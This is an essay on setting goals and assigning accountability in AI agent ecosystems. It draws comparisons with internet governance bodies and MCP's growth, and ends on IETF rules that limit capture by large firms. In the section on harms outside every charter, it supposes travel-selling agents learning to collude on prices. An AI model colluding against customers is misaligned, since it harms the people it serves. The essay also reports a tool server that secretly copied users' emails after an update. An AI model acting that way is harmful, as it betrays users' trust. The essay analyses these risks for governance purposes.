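# Setting goals and assigning accountability for AI ecosystems with no central controller

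## AI services without a common owner, and the internet bodies they are compared with

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as buying, booking or sending messages, for a person or an organisation. Since late 2024, companies have been connecting their agents to one another's tools and services across the internet. The result is an agent ecosystem, in which agents, tools, models and services belong to many owners and interact without a common operator. Nobody has the authority to set goals for everyone in such a system or to decide who is accountable for its mistakes, which makes both hard to do.

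The internet has had this difficulty for decades because no company or government runs it. Its networks connect by choice, and a few organisations with narrow remits maintain the rules that all the networks need. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026), in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, compare the internet with AI ecosystems in detail and judge the analogy imperfect but informative.

### How separate services come to act together

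A large language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots, produces text. It can draft an email, but to send one it needs a tool, a function it can call to read, analyse or change something outside itself. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts 177,436 such tools by what they let an AI agent do. Tools that change things rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, as estimated from downloads.

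Software was buying advertising and trading shares long before AI agents existed. According to Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, people fixed the objectives and permitted actions of those older programs in advance, so an observer could mostly list at the design stage what a program might do and how it might fail. An agent, by contrast, works out its own intermediate steps and picks its tools as it goes, so nobody can write the full list beforehand.

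Agents get tools through tool servers, small programs that each offer one or more tools and that anyone may publish. An agent and a server need a protocol, a shared set of rules for exchanging messages. The most widely used protocol for this purpose is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released in November 2024. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a fund within the nonprofit Linux Foundation with eight companies in its top membership tier, has overseen MCP since December 2025. A common protocol is useful mostly because it reduces the number of connections developers have to build. *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), an industry guide, gives the example of 10 AI applications and 100 tools, which could need 1,000 custom connections without a shared protocol. With one, each application and each tool implements the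 protocol once, for a total of 110 implementations.

A publisher puts a server online or offers it for download, and may list it in a registry, a public catalogue. A developer adds the server to a configuration file. *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the application that runs the agent reads that file and connects to every server named in it. The server returns a list of its tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and the inputs it needs. The model chooses among tools by reading those descriptions, so a change of wording can change what the agent does. In April 2025 Google released a separate protocol, Agent2Agent, for agents that deal directly with other companies' agents.

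AI services can work together without their owners ever having contact. The publisher of a tool server need not know whose agents will call it, and a firm that uses an agent may never learn which other services that server calls. A delegation chain is the sequence of agents and services through which a person's request passes. Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026), in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, list what one would want to know about each step: which agent is acting, on whose behalf, who authorised it, to do what, and for how long. They worry that a chain may produce good technical records while nobody is accountable for it.

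### The travel bookings

In a hypothetical case, a consulting firm uses company A's office assistant, which runs on a model from company B. To arrange travel, the assistant calls a small developer's tool server, which A's engineers found in a registry run by company C. The server doesn't sell flights itself, so it passes requests to an agent belonging to company D, a travel seller.

The firm's office manager asks the assistant to reserve travel for 40 people for a sales meeting, at the best price. She means a provisional hold, since nobody has settled the date. The firm has told the assistant to seek approval for any purchase above 3,000 dollars. The assistant sends 40 requests, one per traveller, to the server's "reserve" tool. The server adds a preference for the lowest fare, a default its developer introduced in an update the week before, and forwards the requests. D's agent finds the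 lowest fares, which are non-refundable and cost 2,500 dollars each, and issues the tickets. Each purchase is below 3,000 dollars, so no one receives a request for approval, and the firm spends 100,000 dollars on tickets it did not want.

No part is obviously broken. A's assistant kept to the spending limit. B's model took "reserve" to mean "book", which is one of its meanings. C's registry listed a server that worked. The developer documented the new default, and D sold what the message specified. Any of them could have done more (A could have added up the 40 purchases, and D could have questioned a large non-refundable order), but each could also have assumed that someone else in the chain was checking.

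*Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites research on interacting AI systems in which feedback and coupling between agents cause harm even though each system is bounded and well specified. In early 2026, however, Stein described structural risks like these, such as many banking agents withdrawing money at once, as mostly theoretical.

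The missing safeguards in the example are realistic, though. MCP allows a publisher to label a tool as read-only or destructive, which warns an agent before it calls the tool. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 servers at random from those that users install on their own machines through npm, a software catalogue. Of these, 195 ran, and 58.8% of the tools they offered had no such labels. Publishers labelled either all of a server's tools or none. The protocol also lets a server pause to request the user's confirmation, and since the July revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026) the server no longer needs to hold a connection open while it waits. The developer in the example had not built in a confirmation step.

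### How many servers there are

By February 2026, about 15 months after MCP launched, there were over 70,000 potential MCP servers. Bucknall and colleagues compare this growth with that of the internet, which took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of hosts, or connected computers.

The 70,000 comes from Stein, whose search of the code-sharing site GitHub and of Smithery, a commercial registry, found 73,338 candidates. Stein then removed duplicates, projects with no endorsements from other users, entries that were not servers and servers without clearly defined tools, which left 19,388. *Hobbes' Internet Timeline* (Zakon, 1997) records 23 hosts in 1971 on ARPANET, the US military research network from which the internet grew. *Number of hosts connected to the Internet, from 1981 through 1994* (Savetz, 1994) gives 28,174 hosts for December 1987 and 159,000 for October 1989. The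 count therefore passed 70,000 some 18 to 20 years after ARPANET began operating in late 1969, which matches "two decades", but five to seven years after January 1983, when ARPANET switched to TCP/IP, the protocols that the internet still uses.

MCP grew faster even by the smaller count of 19,388. But a host was a machine that an institution had to buy and maintain, while a tool server is a program that costs almost nothing to publish. AI lowers that cost further. Stein found signs of AI coding assistance in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and in 62% in February 2026. The comparison is therefore good evidence of how fast servers are published, but rather weak evidence of how much anyone depends on them.

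Newer counts are higher. Tounoussi and colleagues searched five directories, six package registries and public code, and had found 78,302 candidate projects by June 2026, including an unknown share of false positives. Counts of the official MCP registry are narrower but more recent. Afsar counted 16,548 servers in it on 14 July and 24,135 on 22 August. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, found 49,562 records on 24 October. The tracker in *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* had reached 64,935 by 15 November, so the registry alone now holds almost as many entries as Stein's whole search produced in February.

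Of the servers Afsar sampled, 48.8% completed a connection, 13.3% required credentials first, and 37.5% failed to start. Afsar tried each server once and repaired nothing, so 48.8% is a lower bound. The sample was drawn from a group that made up less than a third of the registry. Servers that companies host remotely may do better.

Downloads of the software kits that developers use to build on MCP have also grown. The Model Context Protocol project put them at close to half a billion a month in July 2026, while Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported on the same day that they had passed 400 million. The guide's tracker counts about 656 million downloads of just two of the kits in the 30 days to mid-November. A download is an installation, often an automatic one, and is weak evidence that an agent ever called a tool.

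### The internet bodies

Most of the organisations below use some form of multistakeholder governance, in which companies, governments, engineers and civil society take part and governments do not decide alone.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the protocols that move data, including TCP/IP and the web protocol HTTP, but it cannot make anyone use them. It has no formal membership and decides by rough consensus, which requires participants to answer objections but does not require unanimity or a formal vote.

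The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian nonprofit founded in 1998, coordinates the domain name system, the directory that turns a name like example.com into a numerical address. It decides which new endings may join .com and .org, and on what terms companies may run them. Its remit does not cover what people publish on the websites under those names.

Five regional internet registries hand out blocks of numerical addresses to networks and record who holds them. The regions are North America, Europe and its neighbours, Asia and the Pacific, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Africa. The registries cannot make a network operator carry traffic to those addresses.

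The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) develops standards for web pages, including rules for layout and for making pages usable by disabled people. Browser makers choose which of these standards to support, and W3C cannot force them to adopt any.

The CA/Browser Forum is a group of browser makers and certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for a website's identity. It sets minimum rules for issuing certificates but cannot shut out a certificate authority that breaks them. Each browser maker does that on its own. This makes browser makers gatekeepers, companies that can shut out a service in practice by refusing to connect, list or trust it.

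The United Nations has convened the Internet Governance Forum every year since 2006 so that governments, companies and civil society can discuss internet policy. The forum makes no binding decisions.

These bodies differ a good deal in leverage. ICANN and the regional registries control something that others need and can attach conditions to it. The IETF and W3C can rely only on the quality of their documents and people's habit of following them. In the travel example, the people who maintain MCP are in roughly the IETF's position. C has less leverage than the address registries it resembles, because a developer who knows where to find a server can add it to the configuration file whether or not C lists it.

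### Success, capture and stall

What these bodies achieved should be judged by the same test in every case. A case is a success if the body reached the decision it set out to reach, those who had to act on the decision adopted it, and the result served the body's stated purpose. It is a capture if the body's decisions came to serve one participant or group against that purpose. It is a stall if the body missed its own deadlines without deciding, or made a decision that was not adopted.

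Capture is the easiest of these to allege. Having many company employees in a meeting creates an opportunity for it, but the evidence has to be a decision that wrongly favored company interests. Wide adoption does not rule out capture, since a standard that everyone uses may still serve one firm at the expense of the rest.

Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), the official rival to TCP/IP in the 1980s, is an example of a standards effort that stalled. The European Community and large vendors such as IBM endorsed it. Formal committees spent years on complete specifications, but almost nobody adopted the full suite. By the early 1990s, many of those committees were coordinating their work by email over TCP/IP.

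The verdict also depends on when it is made. MCP's July 2026 revision changed how an agent opens a conversation with a server, so an agent that supports only the new version cannot connect to a server that supports only the old one. Wang and colleagues tested 1,000 registry entries in October and again in November. Among those whose version they could observe, 79.7% supported only the old version in October and 72.9% in November. They saw 27 servers add the new version between the two tests, 16 of them under a single domain. The project made and published its decision, which meets that half of the test. Adoption is unfinished, but four months is early, and the project promises at least twelve months' notice before it withdraws a feature, though the same percentages two years from now would count as a stall.

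### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

MCP lets agents of different makes call tools in a single format, much as TCP/IP let computers of different makes exchange data. Both protocols are meant to provide interoperability, and both have network effects. Each new adopter makes the protocol more useful to the others but harder to change later, because so many people have to switch at once. Adoption is voluntary in both cases. A small group approves the text, outside developers implement it and may deviate from it, and the group's power lasts as long as others follow. I expect the internet's experience of getting standards adopted to carry over better than anything else in its record.

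Agent protocols differ from the early internet in who funded them. The US Department of Defense paid for the early internet, and a loose group of graduate students designed ARPANET's first protocol for communication between computers. Companies have paid for nearly all the agent protocols in use, and Bucknall and colleagues note that these companies may regard the protocols as commercial assets. The contrast is weaker today than in the internet's founding years, because technology companies now employ people to work full-time on IETF standards.

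Speed matters because it affects whether engineers can settle their working habits before a system is widely used. The IETF dates from January 1986, and Savetz counts 1,961 hosts in October 1985. Restrictions on commercial traffic lasted until 1995. The engineers had years to settle their working habits among a few thousand machines, most of them in universities and research institutes. By contrast, MCP already had more than 10,000 active servers, by the project's own count, when the AAIF took it over.

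Many agents run on the same few models, so a fault in one model reaches every agent built on it, as Stein points out. D's agent might well run on B's model too, in which case one change at B would alter both sides of the conversation about the flights. The early internet also had shared weaknesses. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disabled over 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the total. But no company could alter all those machines overnight, whereas B can come close to doing that with the agents that run on its model. Computing power is concentrated as well. Amazon's cloud division, Google and Microsoft rent it out to much of the industry, and all three sit in the AAIF's top tier alongside the model makers Anthropic and OpenAI. This concentration also has a benefit, because a handful of firms could repair a fault or enforce a rule faster than thousands of universities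 could.

The last difference seems to me the most serious. The parts of an agent ecosystem change their behaviour with each update. Bucknall and colleagues observe that fraud against people exploits weaknesses that hardly vary from year to year, whereas the models inside agents change within months, and their weaknesses change too. Some updates will remove weaknesses. Tool servers also change. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) counted 72,606 published versions of 21,643 servers in the official registry, more than three per server in about a year. None of those records includes the definitions of the server's tools, because the registry's format has no place for them. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) followed servers for 89 days and found that three-quarters never changed their registry entry, but the tools behind an unchanged entry can still change.

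This has already done harm. An unofficial server for the email service Postmark built up trust over 15 versions before its publisher added a hidden function that copied users' emails to an outside address. Anyone who inspected and approved the server before that update would have been right at the time. Internet bodies have long experience of checking whether software follows a published standard, but a single check of that kind would not have caught the change to the Postmark server or the new default fare in the travel example.

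## Choosing the goals that need common agreement

The owners of the services in an agent ecosystem could try to agree on one objective for the whole system, such as serving the interests of the people the agents act for. Or they could agree only on a short list of conditions that every service must meet, and otherwise pursue their own ends. Traffic law takes the second approach. It requires drivers to keep to one side of the road and stop at red lights, but lets them choose their own destinations.

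### One objective or several conditions

The main argument for a shared objective is that the way services combine can cause harm. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, 2025) sorts failures among agents into miscoordination (agents with compatible aims get in each other's way), conflict (their aims clash) and collusion (they cooperate at someone else's expense). The travel bookings were mostly miscoordination, since no company in the chain set out to sell unwanted tickets to the firm. An objective for the whole system would cover such a case even if nobody had foreseen it.

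The objective is hard to write down. If all the companies had adopted "get the customer the lowest price", the 40 purchases would have met it, because the non-refundable fares were the cheapest. If they had adopted "serve the customer's interests" instead, the purchases would have violated it, but someone would first have had to establish what the office manager's interests were, and every company in the chain could have argued in good faith that it had served them. A court can settle such an argument months later, but an agent in the middle of a transaction has to guess.

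Conditions would have done better here. These three would each have helped:

- A request that commits money states whether the commitment is provisional or binding.
- A spending limit applies to the total for a task, however many messages the agent sends.
- A service that adds to an instruction, or changes it, records the change and passes the record on.

Under the first condition, D's agent would have refused the requests because they did not state whether they were binding. Under the second, A's assistant would have compared the $100,000 with the $3,000 limit and asked for approval. Under the third, D and later the firm would have seen that the preference for the lowest fare came from the tool server. D could still try to sell as many flights as possible under all three conditions. An outsider could test each condition with a trial request.

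Good conditions are easy to write for an accident that has already happened. If D's agent had booked refundable seats for the wrong week, all three conditions could have held and the firm would still have had a problem. Lists also tend to grow, because people think of new entries after each accident, and thousands of publishers then have to implement them.

One way to keep the list short is to include only goals a company can't meet alone. Company A can add up its own customer's purchases without anyone's permission, so the spending limit doesn't need common agreement. But A can't make D's agent understand a "provisional" label unless both use the same label, and A can't see what the tool server changed unless the server reports it.

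### How the internet bodies kept their goals small

The designers of TCP/IP required very little of the networks that joined. David Clark, who led the protocol work for most of the 1980s, explained why in a 1988 paper, *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*. The main goal was to connect existing networks. To take part, a network had to carry a packet, a small block of data, of reasonable size and with reasonable but not perfect reliability. The computers at either end determined what the packets were for and handled everything else.

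OSI's committees, which worked under the International Organization for Standardization from the late 1970s, wanted to specify everything from the physical connection up to email and file transfer. Telephone companies and computer makers wanted different designs, and the committees often resolved this by including both. Their transport standard, which did the same job as TCP, came in five classes, so two products could both comply and still be unable to connect. Government backing was not enough to make OSI succeed. In 1988 the United States issued a rule that made OSI compulsory in federal purchases of networking products from 1990, but it withdrew the requirement in 1995.

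Narrow goals were only part of the reason TCP/IP prevailed over OSI. The US Defense Department paid for a version of TCP/IP that universities could get almost free with the Unix operating system, while OSI had few working products to offer. People were also willing to adopt individual parts of OSI, though not the whole suite. The certificates that prove a website's identity, for example, still follow X.509, a format from OSI's work on directories.

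The small goals of TCP/IP had a drawback. Clark listed seven secondary goals in order of importance, and the last was accountability for the network's resources, meaning a record of who had used how much. He explained that the designers were building for the military, and that designers of a commercial network would have roughly reversed the order. A network of agents that spend other people's money is highly commercial, so its designers can keep their list as short as Clark's but probably can't rank the goals the same way.

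ICANN shows how to keep a goal narrow once an organisation has staff, income and something that others need. It rewrote its bylaws in 2016, as the US government gave up its supervisory role. The bylaws confine ICANN to coordinating names, numerical addresses and a few related technical records, and specifically forbid it to regulate the services that use domain names or the content those services carry.

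ICANN's limited role faced a hard test in February 2022, when Ukraine's government asked it to revoke Russia's country domains, including .ru. ICANN refused within days, saying that its job was to keep the internet working and not to take sides. People who wanted ICANN to help impose sanctions had reason to be disappointed, but other governments would soon want to replace a directory that dropped a country at its enemy's request. Hostile states still share ICANN's directory partly because of this restriction on its role.

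The lesson applies only partly to agents, because a listed tool may itself be harmful, whereas a domain name is harmless until someone uses it. Company C, which runs the registry in the travel example, could likewise promise to keep accurate listings and not to judge what the listed servers do. But a real registry operator that made this promise without exceptions would have no grounds for removing something like the email server that began copying users' messages to an outsider.

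### What became of the broad goals

Governments have also tried to define the whole field of internet governance at once. At a United Nations summit in Tunis in 2005, they agreed on a working definition, which the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) restates. The definition covers the shared principles, norms, rules, decision-making procedures and programmes that shape how the internet develops and how people use it. Governments, the private sector and civil society are to develop and apply these "in their respective roles".

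That definition covers everything from undersea cables to hate speech. It was useful because it gave companies and civil society a recognised place beside governments. It is weak as a goal because nobody could ever breach it, and governments have argued for two decades about what the respective roles are. The same summit called for "enhanced cooperation" on public policy for the internet, and a later UN working group was asked to recommend how to bring it about. That effort stalled in January 2018, when the group finished without agreeing on recommendations. The 2025 resolution recalls the group's work without taking it further.

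The Internet Governance Forum also came out of Tunis, and it has fared better because it has the more modest task of discussion. The General Assembly renewed the forum's mandate for five years in 2010 and for ten in 2015, then made the forum permanent on 17 December 2025 in resolution A/RES/80/173. Under that resolution, the forum reports the outcomes of its meetings to UN bodies, and the General Assembly calls on those bodies to take the outcomes into account.

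In *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF*, written for the Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet, Rosas (2025) calls the outcome a significant victory and expects the forum to be able to plan for the long term. More than 170 national, regional and youth forums now follow the same pattern. The forum's funding is less certain, and the resolution that made the forum permanent also invites the UN Secretary-General to propose how to fund it sustainably.

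The forum is a success by its own purpose, because people come and governments have just chosen to keep it. Its lack of power probably helped it survive, since no government has had to fear its decisions. A similar forum for AI agents could show which problems people care about, but someone else would have to turn those problems into conditions that a tool server either meets or fails.

### Two proposals in Vienna

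The IETF keeps its goals narrow by making each working group write a charter, a page or two that states what the group will produce and what it will not work on. Before a group exists, its supporters usually present the idea at an open session, where attendees discuss the charter and indicate support or opposition in a non-binding show of hands. The IETF held two such sessions on AI agents within three days of each other in Vienna in July 2026.

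The larger one concerned agentproto, short for Agent Communication Protocols. A January post, the IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026), had listed a wide range of open questions: how agents find one another, what background they pass along, how people control permissions and privacy, how agents handle speech and images as well as text, and how humans stay involved. By July the supporters had narrowed these to two items: a "session" protocol to keep track of a long interaction among several agents and several media, and a "framework" to explain how sessions fit with existing work. In their slides, which are among the IETF papers for the session, they left discovery, identity and authorisation to other groups.

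They illustrated the need with a business trip. A traveller tells an assistant to cancel the hotel but keep the flight, and the cancellation has to reach the right services across several companies. The IETF's attendance list has 368 names. The draft record, the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), gives these results:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
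| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should a group form with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
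| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Of those with an opinion on each question, three-quarters wanted a group with this charter and three-quarters thought the charter's scope was wrong. Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia, one of the presenters, cautioned that people should not confuse "is it correct" with "is it complete". Perhaps many in the room wanted a group to exist and expected to fix the scope later. The last two rows are more worrying because more than three times as many people offered to write or review documents as offered to build anything, a pattern familiar from the OSI committees.

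Ted Hardie, a long-standing IETF participant, objected that the real task was to pass context from one party to the next across trust boundaries, and suggested rewriting the charter around that. Brian Trammell asked for the smallest set of features that agents need and other programs lack. Stephen Farrell preferred to drop the framework and wait until someone had proved that agents can pass authorisation along safely. Others pointed out that MCP and Agent2Agent already handle context, and asked why their users would rebuild on something new. MCP's developers were about to remove sessions from their protocol, in the revision dated five days later.

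The area director, the IETF official responsible for the proposal, promised a new mailing list, and the chairs took the scope back to revise it on that list. Someone from the MCP project had already proposed changes to the charter text. The effort was still active in the autumn: an IETF charter approved in October names agentproto among the groups to coordinate with, and the IETF's November agenda for a separate session on auditing what agents do lists it as related work. Neither document shows whether agentproto had become a chartered group by then.

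The October charter is for DAWN (Discovery of Agents With Names), the subject of the other Vienna session. It deals with how a program finds out that an agent exists and how to reach it. Its supporters had broad aims at first, and people at the session wondered whether a program should be able to ask the whole internet who can translate French into English. Jonathan Rosenberg, who had helped start the agentproto effort, called internet-wide discovery unsolvable. Éric Vyncke, the area director, insisted on a narrow scope to avoid trying to "boil the ocean", according to the IETF (2026) notes of the session.

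Some participants thought the narrow version left out the part that mattered. Usama Sardar argued that trust should be in scope because some of the agents people discover may be malicious. Eric Rescorla, who edited the current version of the encryption protocol that secures websites, complained that the group would solve the really easy problem and had no plan for anything difficult.

Vyncke's side won. Under its charter, *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), the IETF group will specify how a program obtains minimal public information about an agent, such as its type, address, protocol and services. The method is meant to work within a local network or an organisation, and between parties that already trust one another. The charter excludes searching the wider internet, managing the identity of agents, and evaluating whether to trust them.

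Vyncke predicted in July that the group could be ready to start in November, and its approved charter is dated 22 October. The IETF therefore approved the narrow proposal three months after the session, while the broader one went back for rewriting. That fits the pattern of TCP/IP and OSI, but it is only one pair of cases, and finding an agent is easier than managing a conversation among several. A narrow scope also doesn't guarantee agreement. The IETF's AI preferences group has had trouble agreeing on a way for websites to tell AI companies how they may use their content. DAWN's own success is only partial so far, because it has approval to write a protocol but still has to write it and get it adopted.

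In the travel example, A's assistant could use DAWN's protocol to learn that D's agent exists, takes bookings and accepts a given message format. The assistant could then skip the small developer's server and so avoid the unwanted default. But it still couldn't learn whether D's agent treats "reserve" as a purchase.

### Five candidate goals

If narrow goals win wider agreement, someone has to propose which ones agents need. In early 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems interact, and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, held a workshop in Paris with 40 experts (Cooperative AI Foundation, *When AI Agents Meet*). The resulting memo names five areas for action, which the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* summarises as identify, evaluate, monitor, report and incentivise. A fair test of each is whether an outsider with the relevant records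 could give a yes-or-no answer on whether a company had done it.

"Identify" comes closest to passing. It calls for standard IDs for agents and for registries of models. An agent either presents an ID in the agreed format or it doesn't, and anyone who receives its messages can check. (Whether the ID leads to a person or company that will answer for the agent is a harder matter.)

The "Report" goal could pass with some drafting. The memo calls for ways to report incidents before they grow into wider failures. Checking this requires a definition of an incident, a deadline and a recipient for the reports. The travel purchases show why the definition is the hard part, since D's records contain 40 ordinary sales.

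Outsiders can only partly check "Evaluate", which calls for testing agents with other agents, in controlled environments, for conflict, collusion and vulnerability to manipulation. They can confirm that a company ran a test, but it is harder to confirm that the test was good, because the result depends on which other agents took part. For example, A's assistant might do well against last month's version of D's agent and badly against this month's.

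"Monitor" means continuous monitoring and automatic containment at the speed agents act. Each company can watch its own part of a chain, but making this a goal for the whole system requires someone who can see the whole chain, and nobody does. A stock exchange, by contrast, can halt trading because all trades pass through it.

"Incentivise" covers liability, insurance and purchasing standards. Legislators, insurers and large customers are responsible for using these to get companies to meet conditions. "Incentivise" contains no requirements for a tool publisher to comply with.

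AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* gives a shorter list of three functions: attributing actions to particular agents, shaping how agents interact, and detecting and addressing harmful actions. Attribution appears in both lists and is the easiest to check, so it is the best candidate for early agreement. "Shaping interactions" needs the same work as "evaluate" and "monitor" before anyone could say that a company had failed at it.

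### A new institution or a network of evaluators

Governments, by contrast, have started with the question of who should oversee the most capable AI models. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) carried the names of leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission when it was published on 21 September. Four days later, Perspektif's Turkish-language report *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) counted 26 countries, not including the United States or China. Komaitis's *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (2026) put the number at more than 30 by mid-October.

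The signatories want companies to test models before release and to let qualified outsiders evaluate them. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reaches certain levels of capability. The call addresses models and would affect agents indirectly, through the models they share.

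There is a good case for the institution, partly because voluntary bodies have limited power. An evaluator can publish a warning, but it can't oblige governments to meet about it. If one country requires testing and another doesn't, a developer can release its model from the second. The institution would also give smaller countries access to expertise they couldn't afford alone, and it could feasibly inspect the few companies that build the most capable models.

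Konstantinos Komaitis, a specialist in internet governance, supports the testing but doubts the institution. He points to the response to the Morris worm of 1988. The United States set up a coordination centre for computer emergencies, but it did not become a world authority. Separate response teams appeared in different countries and industries, and from 1990 a forum called FIRST connected them. Komaitis wants AI evaluators to grow in the same way, close to where people use the systems. A researcher in Nairobi may notice a problem with language or public services that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss. Governments would also depend less on AI companies for the evidence they need to regulate them. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* makes the related argument that a system with many centres can survive the failure of any one.

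The comparison with the response teams is weak in one respect, because those teams mostly worked on networks whose owners wanted their help, whereas an AI evaluator needs access to a model whose owner may prefer to keep it closed. Komaitis knows this and lists controlled access to models among his network's requirements, along with accreditation for evaluators and common standards for their work. But somebody has to accredit the evaluators and persuade companies to grant access, so the network needs at least a small central body.

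The institution's weakness is its membership. The most capable models come from American companies and the next most capable from Chinese ones, so a body without either country would have little to verify. There is little sign of the two coming together. Although all 193 UN members met in Geneva in July for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two countries moving further apart over the summer.

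The two sides agree more on goals than on organisation. Both want independent testing, comparable standards and shared incident reports. Teige (2026) reports in *Finland's AI Safety Push* that governments, researchers and large AI companies pledged in Paris on 9 November to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. People can start on both tasks before anyone decides whether a new institution should exist.

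### Harms that fall outside every charter

A serious objection to narrow goals is that each group can do its job well while nobody is responsible for social harms. Suppose the agents of several travel sellers learn, without instruction, to keep fares high by matching one another's prices. Every agent has a valid ID, every request is marked as binding or not, and every service records its changes. All the conditions hold, but travellers pay more because the agents are colluding, in Hammond's sense.

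The internet is an uncomfortable precedent, because spam, fraud and harassment spread over protocols that were working properly, and companies, courts and legislators had to deal with the results years later. The usual defence, which is reasonable but limited, is that engineers have no mandate to decide social questions and that governments can pass laws whatever a protocol contains. Consumer law, for example, already applies to D. But laws against price-fixing generally require an agreement between competitors, and software that learns to match prices may never make one.

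Splitting the work into narrow pieces limits duplication but can leave gaps. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, compared the AI work of the two bodies and found less direct duplication than one might expect. At the agentproto session, Altanai Bisht objected that the charter excluded the security of agents' behaviour altogether. Naveed Ihsanullah observed that an audit is of little use unless someone can identify who was responsible for an agent, and that the identity work the charter relied on dealt with short-lived credentials, not lasting ownership. He asked whether the group would name ownership as a missing piece or assume it was covered elsewhere, and if so, where.

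He had proposed a remedy at the DAWN session two days earlier. Before designing the protocol, the group would list the identity and accountability properties it depends on, and state whether DAWN or another group is responsible for each. This would add a few pages without widening the scope. The approved charter commits DAWN to coordinate with the groups that work on identity and authorisation. It leaves trust and identity management to a possible future charter, for DAWN or for another group.

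## Choosing who decides, and preventing capture by the largest firms

Someone has to write down an agent ecosystem's goals and decide when an objection to them has been answered. The largest companies can afford to send the most people to the meetings where this happens. A rule-making body that excluded those companies would lose many of the engineers who understand the systems. It can instead admit them and limit how much influence they gain from their money and headcount. The IETF and the AAIF both do this, but they set very different limits.

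### How the IETF reaches a decision

Anyone may join an IETF working group's mailing list, and people take part as individuals, not as delegates of their employers. Someone who wants a new protocol posts a draft, which the group argues about, mostly by email, and the author revises. When the discussion seems finished, the group's chairs judge whether there is rough consensus. At a meeting they may ask people to hum for or against, which lets them gauge support without counting votes. They then check the result on the mailing list, so that people who couldn't travel can respond. If the group agrees on a document, it goes to the steering group, made up of the IETF chair and the area directors, for final approval.

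Under this rule, one person with an unanswered technical objection can hold up a document even if a hundred others support it. A firm therefore gains little by filling the room with its staff. It would gain more by choosing the chairs, who decide whether an objection has been answered. Area directors appoint the chairs, so control of the IETF depends a good deal on who appoints the area directors.

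A nominating committee does that, under rules set out by Kucherawy, Hinden and Livingood, in *IAB, IESG, IETF Trust, and IETF LLC Selection, Confirmation, and Recall Process*, and since amended. Each year the process runs as follows:

1. The president of the Internet Society appoints a chair for the committee, who has no vote on candidates.
2. People volunteer to serve. They qualify if they attended three of the last five IETF meetings, in person or online. Recent working group chairs and secretaries also qualify, as do people who have written at least two IETF documents in the past five years.
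3. The chair publishes the list of volunteers and a method for drawing ten of them. The method has to use random data that nobody can know beforehand, so that anyone can check the draw afterwards.
4. The chair goes down the list in the order drawn and skips anyone whose employer already has two people on the committee.
5. The ten members consult widely and choose one candidate for each open post. Area directors serve two-year terms, and about half the posts come open each year.
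6. Another body confirms or rejects each candidate. For area directors this is the Internet Architecture Board, which looks after the IETF's long-term technical direction.

Officials can be reappointed any number of times, but they can also be removed early. Twenty people who would qualify for the committee can petition for a recall, provided that no more than two of them share an employer. The Internet Society's president receives the petition but may not judge its merits. A new committee, drawn in the same way, then hears the case and can remove the official by a three-quarters vote. No such committee has ever removed anyone.

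The IETF did not start out with these rules. At first, the unelected Internet Activities Board (later renamed the Internet Architecture Board) chose the IETF's chair. In June 1992 the board proposed basing the next version of the internet's addressing protocol on one from OSI, the rival that the IETF's engineers thought they were beating. The engineers revolted at their next meeting, where David Clark said, in a line that Bucknall and colleagues quote, "We reject: kings, presidents and voting." The board backed down, and a nominating committee took over the appointments.

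### What the draw prevents

Suppose one firm's staff make up 30% of the volunteers. A plain random draw of ten would give the firm three seats on average. In a large pool, the chance of exactly *k* seats is C(10, *k*) × 0.3^*k* × 0.7^(10−*k*), where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of ten. That comes to 3.68% for six seats, 0.90% for seven and 0.16% for eight or more. The firm would therefore have a majority 4.7% of the time, or about one year in 21.

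Even a majority of seats might not give the firm control, because the committee's chair sets the voting rule. Duke (2023), in *Nominating Committee Eligibility*, notes that seven members make a quorum and could almost certainly impose their will. The firm would get seven or more seats in about 1% of draws. Each committee fills only about half the posts, so the firm would also need to be lucky twice.

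The limit of two people per employer reduces the 4.7% to zero. The firm would still get two seats in 85% of draws, so it would be regularly represented on the committee.

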